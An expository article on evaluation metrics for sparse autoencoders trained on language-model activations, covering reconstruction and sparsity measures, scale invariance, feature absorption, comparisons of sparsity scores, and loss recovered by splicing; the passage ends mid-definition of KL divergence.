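# Evaluation metrics for sparse autoencoders on model activations

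## Sparse autoencoders and the basic measures of quality

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, into simpler parts. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the larger model and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something the model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a trained network performs. Researchers use them to trace how a model arrives at an output and to steer its behaviour.

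It is hard to tell whether an SAE has worked, because nobody has a list of the directions a language model really uses. Researchers instead judge an SAE by how closely it reconstructs its inputs, how few directions it needs for each input, and how it does on several less direct tests. These scores do not always agree. Some change when only the scale of the activations changes, so they are a poor basis for comparing layers or models. Others can improve while the learned directions get worse.

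### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. SAE researchers often take their activations from the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream instead of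 interpreting its coordinates.

There may be far more such directions than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the 25th layer of a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them write into the same space. *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examines how a network might represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can use these almost perpendicular directions to represent extra features, but the features then interfere with each other, so that when one is active, others seem slightly active too. This interference does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that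 each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are rarely active together.

The toy model in that paper squeezes a list of feature values x through a narrow layer and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features of unequal importance and a two-dimensional h, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the trained model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Unit vectors at the corners of a pentagon have an overlap of about 0.31 with their neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so one active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for two others. The ReLU deletes the negative readings, and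 a negative bias b can suppress the positive ones. All these overlaps sit in the matrix $W^\top W$, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how its off-diagonal entries grow as the compression gets tighter. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, locates the onset exactly: the vectors can stay perpendicular until the represented features outnumber the dimensions, and from then on they have to overlap.

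Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings about toy networks carry over to real ones, including language models. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, formally state the assumption behind SAEs, which is that an activation is a sum Dz, where D has many more columns than the activation has dimensions, any two columns are nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few entries of z are nonzero. They also collect evidence against it, including "onion-like" representations that no linear readout can reach and concepts, such as the days of the week, that seem to occupy several dimensions. SAEs do not strictly need the assumption to hold. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the model did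 part of its computation in some other form.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f(x), a long and mostly zero vector, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Each entry of the code corresponds to one latent, whose direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. These directions form the dictionary, and their number is its width. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which blurs a distinction that evaluation depends on. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for what the underlying model or data contains. Widths far exceed the dimension of the activations. The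 largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, penalises codes that are not sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Ideally, S would be the number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient. The original method therefore uses the L1 norm, the sum of the latent values, which has two side effects. First, halving every latent value and doubling every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one.

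The other side effect is shrinkage, in which the SAE underestimates the values of active latents. For a single latent with correct value a and SAE output f, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE outputs 0.5 instead of 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this example to motivate their Gated SAE, which separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their values. λ can only be interpreted relative to the size of the activations. If a were 10, the same λ would remove only 5% of the value.

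Most later variants fix a problem caused by combining ReLU with an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE, the type that Gao and colleagues scaled up, keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens have a single active latent and others have more than 80. A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training penalizes the number of active latents directly and uses an approximate gradient to learn the thresholds.

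*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Matryoshka SAE, whose loss sums the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries. The first few latents therefore have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as does each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues has no separate encoder matrix. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the step on what remains.

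Any of these SAEs may contain dead latents, which almost never activate and so waste width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it, and that preventive measures left 7% dead in their largest SAE.

### L0, squared error and variance

Sparsity has a simple standard measure. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per activation:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

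For reconstruction, the mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides that by the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$, and variance explained is the complement:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

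A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. One that only ever outputs the mean has an FVU of 1, and a worse one can exceed 1. (Some authors also divide the MSE by the number of coordinates, which changes its value but not the FVU, provided they treat the denominator in the same way.)

A small case makes the definitions concrete. Take activations with two dimensions and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder measure how far the activation extends along each direction, subtract 1 from the first two results and 2 from the third, and apply the ReLU. The decoder bias is zero. On four activations, whose mean is (1, 1), this gives:

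| Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 17 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 1 | 17 |
| (−3, −4) | (0, 0, 3) | (−1.8, −2.4) | 4 | 41 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2) | 2 | 5 |

The codes contain five non-zero entries over four activations, so L0 is 1.25. The squared errors add up to 8, for an MSE of 2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 80, for a variance of 20. The FVU is 2/20 = 0.1, so the SAE explains 90% of the variance.

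Multiplying all activations and reconstructions by 10 changes the first row to (50, 0) and (40, 0) and raises its squared error from 1 to 100. Every other squared error and every squared distance from the mean also grows a hundredfold, so the MSE rises from 2 to 200 and the variance from 20 to 2,000, but the FVU is still 0.1. In general, scaling by a factor c multiplies the MSE by c² and leaves the FVU unchanged, a property called scale invariance. Because the MSE lacks this property, a reader cannot tell from an MSE of 200 alone whether the SAE is bad or the layer merely has large activations. L0 is also scale-invariant because it counts active latents regardless of their values, whereas the L1 norm grows in proportion to those values.

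Although the FVU is scale-invariant, the SAE itself is not. Feeding the enlarged activations to the same three-latent SAE would lower the FVU, because the SAE's fixed subtractions of 1 and 2 would matter much less. For this reason, researchers often rescale activations before training. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length one, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues normalise their JumpReLU training data so that one set of training parameters transfers fairly reliably between layers and models.

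Researchers compute even the FVU in two ways. StefanHex pointed out in a forum post that some divide the average error by the average variance, as above, while others compute a ratio for each token and then average the ratios. In the example, the second method gives (1/17 + 1/17 + 4/41 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.154, compared with 0.1 for the first. Most of the difference comes from the activation (2, 3), which is close to the mean and so has a small denominator. Either method will usually rank SAEs in the same order if used consistently, but figures from different papers may not be comparable.

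The last of the basic measures compares directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length altogether. The first three reconstructions in the table all have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with their activations, although each is too short, and the fourth scores 0.99. Cosine similarity is therefore a weak test of reconstruction. It suits the comparison of a decoder direction with a known feature, or of two latents from separate training runs, where only the direction matters.

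### The sparsity–fidelity curve

The FVU alone is not enough to rank two SAEs, because an SAE can usually reconstruct activations more accurately by using more latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and width, making codes sparser typically reduces accuracy. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs of one type and width at different values of λ or k, and plot reconstruction quality against L0 to get a sparsity–fidelity curve. One SAE is better than another only if it reconstructs better at equal L0, or equally well at a lower L0. For example, an SAE with an L0 of 40 and an FVU of 0.20 is better than one with an L0 of 40 and an FVU of 0.25. But it cannot be ranked against one with an L0 of 80 and an FVU of 0.15, which is more accurate but less sparse. Researchers need the full curves to tell whether one method is better than the other.

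In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied the procedure at scale, training JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each at three depths of the language model Gemma 2 9B. At any given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least about as well as the TopK ones and better than the Gated ones. The study's main measure of fidelity was the rise in prediction loss when the model runs on the reconstructed activations, and the FVU was secondary.

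That choice of vertical axis can change which method scores better. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower normalised squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but it damaged the model's predictions less only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. They also criticise comparing whichever SAE from each method is nearest to a target L0, since these SAEs can differ considerably in sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends training new SAEs and their baselines over a range of L0 from 20 to 200, because many other scores also vary with sparsity and a method can look better just because it was tested at a favourable L0.

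Comparisons should also hold width fixed. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare squared errors across widths, since a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. An infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every direction in the space and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, without capturing any structure. The same problem occurs at finite width in the four-activation example. If we replace the three latents with four, one pointing at each activation, and keep only the largest latent value each time, L0 falls to 1 and the FVU to 0. The new SAE scores better on both measures even though it has only memorised its data.

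### Why every score is a stand-in

Milder versions of the same failure occur in ordinary training. Suppose a model represents punctuation and commas as separate features, with perpendicular unit vectors p and c. Every comma is punctuation, so a comma produces the activation p + c. A dictionary that matches the model contains p and c, and needs two latents to reconstruct a comma. A dictionary that contains p and the combined direction (p + c)/√2 reconstructs it just as well with one latent. The penalty on active latents therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its comma latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true comma feature and its punctuation latent does not activate on commas.

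This pattern is called feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues reproduced it in synthetic data with a tree of parent and child features. In a standard SAE, the parent latent stopped responding whenever a child feature was active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, their Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than the alternatives but slightly worse reconstruction. Judged only by the sparsity–fidelity curve, they would have ranked lower. Karvonen and colleagues therefore consider the curve necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

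Experimenters can see the mistake in synthetic data because they chose the features. In a language model the features are unknown, and there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the third but conceded that it is slightly circular. Each score on a real model is therefore a proxy for how well the latents match the features. Tests on synthetic data can check that proxy only to the extent that the data resembles a real model's activations.

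A good score should be comparable across layers and models, so that differences in activation scale don't look like differences in quality. It should also rise when an SAE recovers more of the real structure, and stay low when an SAE reconstructs activations by memorising them or by merging distinct features.

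## A sparsity score that does not depend on scale

L0 is scale-invariant but handles noisy data poorly, because it counts a latent with a value of 0.001 the same as one with a value of 10. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) looked for a score that would avoid this problem and still allow comparisons between layers and models. They wanted to test the assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sparse sums of directions, rather than to rank SAEs. Earlier studies had judged a decomposition by how easily someone could describe the inputs that activated each direction, which Deng and colleagues argue is weak evidence for that assumption.

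Their method was sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE that has no trained encoder. An optimization procedure searches for a good code for each activation instead. Given n activations $x_j$ and a dictionary D whose columns have length one, it looks for non-negative codes $\alpha_j$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\|x_j - D\alpha_j\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha_j\|_1\right)$$

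This is the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, averaged over the activations. Scores computed from the codes, the errors and λ therefore also apply to an SAE trained with that penalty.

### Four candidate scores

Deng and colleagues want a score that stays the same when all activations are multiplied by a constant. They also want it to be continuous, so that a small change in the activations changes it only slightly, because real activations will never be exact sums of features. On data in which k features are fully active on average, they want the score to be near k.

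The simplest candidate is the non-zero count, or L0. It is intuitive and scale-invariant but not continuous, since a coefficient that rises from zero to 0.001 raises the count by one. The final loss, the value of $\mathcal{L}$ at the end of training, is continuous but depends on scale.

The other two candidates, which Deng and colleagues believed to be new, both use the largest coefficient as a yardstick. Let M be the largest coefficient in each code, averaged over all activations. The average coefficient norm is

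$$S_p = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \|\alpha_j\|_p^p}{M^p}$$

In practice they set p = 1, so that $S_1$ is the average sum of the coefficients divided by M. If every code has k coefficients of equal size, $S_1$ is exactly k. A coefficient a tenth as large as M adds only 0.1. (As p approaches zero, every non-zero coefficient adds 1 regardless of its size, and the score turns back into the non-zero count.)

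The normalized loss divides the final loss by λM:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda M} = S_1 + \frac{E}{\lambda M}$$

where E is the mean squared error. With perfect reconstruction it equals $S_1$. Otherwise it adds a charge for whatever the code fails to reconstruct, so a code cannot get a good score merely by leaving things out. Deng and colleagues found it the more stable of the two when they varied the training settings, and they relied on it for most of their results on language models.

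### The greedy code and shrinkage

Training alternates between the dictionary and the codes. Several steps of gradient descent improve the dictionary, and a greedy procedure then recomputes each code. It finds the dictionary direction d that has the largest dot product with the activation x and gives it the coefficient

$$\alpha = x \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$$

If α is positive, the procedure subtracts αd from the activation and moves on to the direction with the next largest dot product. It stops at the first coefficient that is zero or negative and sets the remaining ones to zero. The Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents in much the same way.

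Subtracting λ/2 produces the same shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in SAEs. Because d has length one, the loss is smallest when the coefficient equals the dot product minus λ/2. If a direction's dot product is below λ/2, including it would add more to the penalty than it reduces the error, so the procedure leaves it out.

Gao and colleagues trace shrinkage to Tibshirani's 1996 work on the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured it in SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-70m. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, 512, so the loss for each latent is smallest when the SAE underestimates the latent's value by 256 times the penalty coefficient. With their coefficient of 0.002, the underestimate is about 0.51 for every active latent, however strong. Weak features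 therefore lose the largest share of their value, and those below 0.51 should fall to zero. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations.

Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder, with an extra scaling factor for each latent and no sparsity penalty. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and undid about 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions. Their simple formula implies that shrinkage should not depend on how often a feature is active, but the correction each latent needed correlated strongly with its frequency.

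Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that rescaling may not be enough, because the penalty can also lead an SAE to learn worse directions. They measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias γ, the number by which every reconstruction must be divided to give the lowest squared error. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means that the reconstructions are too short. Multiplying activations and reconstructions by the same constant does not change γ.

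In sparse coding, the size of λ decides how much shrinkage there is. Deng and colleagues found by experiment that the best λ is about a tenth of the largest coefficient:

$$\lambda \approx 0.1\,M$$

Since M depends on λ, they begin with a guess, compute the codes, reset λ to a tenth of the new M and repeat. A couple of rounds are usually enough. Under this rule, the procedure always subtracts 5% of M from a coefficient, whatever the scale of the activations, and the normalized loss becomes $S_1 + 10E/M^2$. A squared error equal to a tenth of M² then adds as much to this loss as one extra fully active feature.

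### What happens when the activations grow

Suppose a single activation has the code (2, 1, 1) and a squared error of 0.04, and λ is 0.2. This λ satisfies the rule because it is a tenth of the largest coefficient. The non-zero count is 3, and the average coefficient norm is 4/2 = 2. The final loss is 0.04 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.84, so the normalized loss is 0.84/(0.2 × 2) = 2.1.

Multiplying the activation and its code by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100. The scores then depend on what happens to λ:

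| | Original, λ = 0.2 | Ten times larger, λ = 2 | Ten times larger, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (2, 1, 1) | (20, 10, 10) | (20, 10, 10) |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-zero count | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average coefficient norm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Final loss | 0.84 | 84 | 12 |
| Normalized loss | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The normalized loss stays at 2.1 if λ grows in proportion to the activations, but it rises to 3.0 if λ stays at 0.2, even though the quality of the code has not changed. Scaling the activations by a factor c turns the error term E/(λM) into c²E/(λcM), so at fixed λ the term grows by a factor of c. Here c is 10, and the term rises from 0.1 to 1.0. If λ is also multiplied by c, the factors of c cancel and the term stays the same.

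The last column assumes that the code simply grows tenfold. A procedure that recomputes the code will usually find a different one. The loss for a scaled activation cx and a scaled code cα is

$$c^2\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda c\,\|\alpha\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|\alpha\|_1\right)$$

Multiplying the activations by ten at a fixed λ therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. The penalty becomes weaker relative to the error, and more small coefficients remain nonzero.

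The code in the example, (2, 1, 1, 0), could come from an activation that extends 2.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1 along four perpendicular dictionary directions. With λ = 0.2, the greedy procedure subtracts 0.1 from each, which leaves a squared error of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. If the activation is ten times larger and λ stays the same, the code becomes (20.9, 10.9, 10.9, 0.9). The non-zero count rises from 3 to 4, but the normalized loss is still 2.10 to two decimals. If the 0.1 component instead lay in a direction that the dictionary could not express, the count would stay at 3 and the normalized loss would rise to 2.29.

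So even the non-zero count is scale-invariant only for a given code. Coding and scoring together are scale-invariant only if λ grows in proportion to the activations. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on all layers of GPT-2 with one penalty coefficient had vastly different L0 values from layer to layer, and attributes the differences to the size of the activations. Normalizing the activations before training is meant to avoid this.

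### The test on synthetic data

To check the scores against a known answer, Deng and colleagues generated artificial activations with 256 dimensions. They drew 1,024 feature directions at random and made each feature active with probability *a*/1,024, independently of the others, so *a* features were active on average. Each active feature got a random strength between 0 and 1. They summed the features, centred the result and added a little Gaussian noise. They learned a dictionary of 2,048 directions from 16,384 such activations.

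Because the average strength is one half, they took a/2 as the correct score instead of a. This is slightly too low for $S_1$, since the strongest of several random strengths is usually below 1. With ten features active on average, even perfect codes would give an M of about 0.9 and an $S_1$ of about 5.6 instead of 5. The difference is small compared with the range the test covered.

The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss followed the true value closely up to about 20, which corresponds to about 40 active features. Beyond that they levelled off, so a reading near the plateau means only that the data is not very sparse. As more random directions are added together, their sum looks more like Gaussian noise, and at some point no method that relies on sparsity can separate them. The non-zero count was too high, and the final loss was not comparable with the true value.

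A good score should also be clearly higher on data that is not a sparse sum. Deng and colleagues compared sparse data with 5, 10 and 20 active features with three controls:

- a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction
- a heavy-tailed distribution, with directions drawn as in the Gaussian but with lengths that are occasionally enormous
- a Rademacher distribution, in which every coordinate is randomly positive or negative but always has the same size

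The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss separated all three controls from the sparse data. The non-zero count did not reliably distinguish the heavy-tailed control. The final loss did not reliably distinguish the Gaussian control, even after the researchers rescaled all datasets to the same average length. Both of these scores were already in use, and either could have led a researcher to see sparse structure in data that had none.

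Deng and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. Halving or doubling the noise made little difference. When they doubled the dictionary to 4,096 directions, four times the number of true features, the highest value that the scores tracked well fell only to about 16. With 2,048 true features instead of 1,024, the scores tracked the correct value up to about 32. The number of dimensions mattered more. The results were good at 512 dimensions, but at 64 the scores made it hard to tell data with 20 active features from the controls. The researchers suggest that this is because 20 features are a considerable fraction of 64 dimensions, so such data is hardly sparse.

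In all these variations, the dictionary had at least as many directions as there were true features. The test therefore does not cover the case where features outnumber directions, though a language model may well have more features than any dictionary that is practical to train. It also leaves out correlated features. Each feature was active independently of the rest, so the data contained no hierarchies, such as a comma feature that is active only when a punctuation feature is, and training put little pressure on the dictionary to merge two features into one direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later built such a hierarchy into their synthetic data.

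The largest omission is that Deng and colleagues compared only the level of sparsity with the truth, not the directions. A dictionary could have the right sparsity and the wrong directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives an extreme example, from synthetic data with about 12,000 true features. A Matching Pursuit SAE did slightly better than a ReLU SAE on both sparsity (60 latents per activation versus 63) and variance explained (47% versus 44%). But on a score from 0 to 1 for how well the learned directions matched the true ones, the Matching Pursuit SAE got 0.01 and the ReLU SAE got 0.55.

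### Token embeddings and the layers of BERT

Deng and colleagues first applied the normalized loss to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before considering context. They used four small versions of Google's early language model BERT, three models trained on simple children's stories (TinyStories), and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The dictionaries had eight times as many directions as the embeddings had dimensions and explained over 90% of the variance in every model.

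In every model, the normalized loss was far below that of Gaussian data and within the range where the score had been accurate on synthetic data. Deng and colleagues conclude that the score approximates the true number of active features, provided that the embeddings are sparse sums of features. The score rose with embedding size, but more slowly, and was slightly lower for BERT than for the TinyStories models. Some of the directions were easy to interpret. The three strongest in GPT-2's embedding of "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

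The comparison with a Gaussian is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Gaussian varied equally in all directions, while real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. A Gaussian with the same uneven spread as the embeddings would have fewer effective dimensions and might also score well below the reference, even without any sparse features. Deng and colleagues did not include this control.

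For the later layers, they ran the four BERT models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and learned a separate dictionary for each layer. All layers were sparse. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, and the score rose through the middle layers, then fell towards the end. They attribute this to the model detecting more and more features as it processes the text, then keeping only the ones it needs for its prediction. The average coefficient norm followed a similar pattern.

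The researchers lacked the computing power to use the adaptive rule for λ in these experiments. They trained with λ = 0.1 throughout and then computed the final codes with one fixed value for each model: 0.0027 for BERT Tiny, 0.0037 for Mini, 0.0047 for Small and 0.01 for Medium. They chose these values so that the codes would explain at least 98% of the variance in every layer. Because all the layers of a model shared one λ, whatever the size of their activations, the normalized loss was not strictly scale-invariant in the comparison where scale invariance mattered most.

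It is hard to say how much this affected the result. BERT normalizes the output of each layer, which limits the differences in scale but does not remove them, because the model then rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* offers some independent support for the pattern. Its SAEs, trained on GPT-2, were designed to remove the influence of activation size, and the total size of their codes also rose and then fell with depth. But the BERT study used networks with only two to eight layers, so much larger models may not follow the same curve.

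### The Gini index, Hoyer's measure and later SAE research

Sparsity is a much older concern than SAEs, and other fields had already studied how to measure it. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, took their criteria largely from research on inequality, on the idea that a sparse vector resembles a society in which a few people own nearly everything. They tested fifteen measures against six criteria. The results for four of them were:

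| Criterion | What it requires | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving value from a large entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by a constant changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding a constant to all entries lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Joining a vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | no | no | no | yes |
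| Bill Gates | Making one entry ever larger raises sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Babies | Adding a zero entry raises sparsity | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, met all six. For N entries sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\left(\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

Hoyer's measure failed only on cloning. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced it to control how an algorithm divides data such as images of faces into parts. It compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector:

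$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

The Hoyer score, which is based on the ratio of a vector's L1 norm to its L2 norm, is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equal. Both norms grow in proportion to the vector, so their ratio does not depend on scale. *DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) squares the ratio, which then runs from 1 to N, the same range as a count of non-zero entries.

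The squared ratio meets Deng and colleagues' requirements too, although it was not among their candidates. It equals k for k equal coefficients, it does not depend on scale, and it changes smoothly as long as the code is not zero. For any single code it lies between the average coefficient norm and the non-zero count. The code (2, 1, 1) shows how the measures differ, both when the code grows tenfold and when the dictionary gains three latents that are never active:

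| Measure | (2, 1, 1) | (20, 10, 10) | (2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| L1 norm | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Squared L1/L2 ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Average coefficient norm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Gini index | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The last column shows why the Gini index, which does best on Hurley and Rickard's criteria, is a poor choice for SAEs. Adding dead latents makes a code score as much sparser on both the Gini index and Hoyer's measure, even though the SAE uses the same three latents as before. The Babies criterion requires this, but it makes an SAE's score depend on its width. The Gini index also barely changes with L0 at realistic widths. If k latents out of N are equally active, it equals 1 − k/N. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, doubling L0 from 50 to 100 lowers the index only from 0.997 to 0.994.

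Later SAE researchers have mainly adopted Hoyer's ratio, and have used it more often for training than for evaluation. An SAE can always lower an L1 penalty by scaling down all its latent values, but this leaves the ratio unchanged. Yang and colleagues, who used the squared ratio to remove unneeded weights from neural networks, show that minimizing it pushes an entry towards zero only if the entry's absolute value is below a threshold, which is the sum of the squares of the entries divided by the sum of their absolute values. Entries above the threshold grow. For (2, 1, 1) the threshold is 6/4 = 1.5, so the two smaller entries shrink and the largest grows.

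In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) use a version of Hoyer's measure to avoid shrinkage and dead latents in autoencoders whose latents respond to products of coordinates. They compute it for each latent over a large batch of inputs, which encourages each latent to respond to few inputs rather than each input to activate few latents.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) added the L1/L2 ratio as a penalty to TopK SAEs on three image models. It scored latents by how similar their activating images were to each other. The penalty improved this score in 16 of 18 settings without harming reconstruction, but a plain L1 penalty on the latents that TopK had not selected improved it more in all 18. That L1 penalty still depends on scale, but it avoids most of the shrinkage that L1 usually causes because it does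 not apply to the selected latents.

*SCoCCA* (2026), a study of concepts shared by images and text, uses Hoyer's measure as an evaluation score, as does *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025). The Gini index is used elsewhere in machine learning. For example, *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) applies it to the activations of networks trained with reinforcement learning.

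The normalized loss seems to have had little influence on how researchers evaluate SAEs. One obstacle is that it needs a λ, which TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't have. The average coefficient norm doesn't need one, but L0 is still the usual choice, for example in *Beyond SAEs* and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports the mean L1 norm alongside L0, but the L1 norm changes with the scale of the activations. L0 is easier to justify for SAEs than for Deng and colleagues' greedy codes, because TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance and JumpReLU removes small values with a threshold.

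## Loss recovered: running the model on the reconstruction

Sparsity scores and squared error don't measure how a reconstruction affects the language model's later computation. Two reconstructions with the same squared error can have very different effects. An error in a direction that later layers rely on can ruin the model's predictions, while an equally large error in a direction they barely use has little effect. Gao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-2 small and GPT-4 on their SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text.

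### Splicing, delta loss and KL divergence

The procedure, called splicing, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text as usual and record the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.
2. Run it again on the same text, but stop at the layer on which the SAE was trained and pass the activations through the SAE.
3. Put the reconstructions in place of the activations and let the remaining layers run unchanged.
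4. Compare the new predictions with the original ones.

The usual comparison uses the model's cross-entropy loss (CE), which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Even a perfect reconstruction leaves the model with its ordinary loss, so Gao and colleagues report only the increase, or delta loss:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

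They also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p with the spliced probabilities q over the whole vocabulary:

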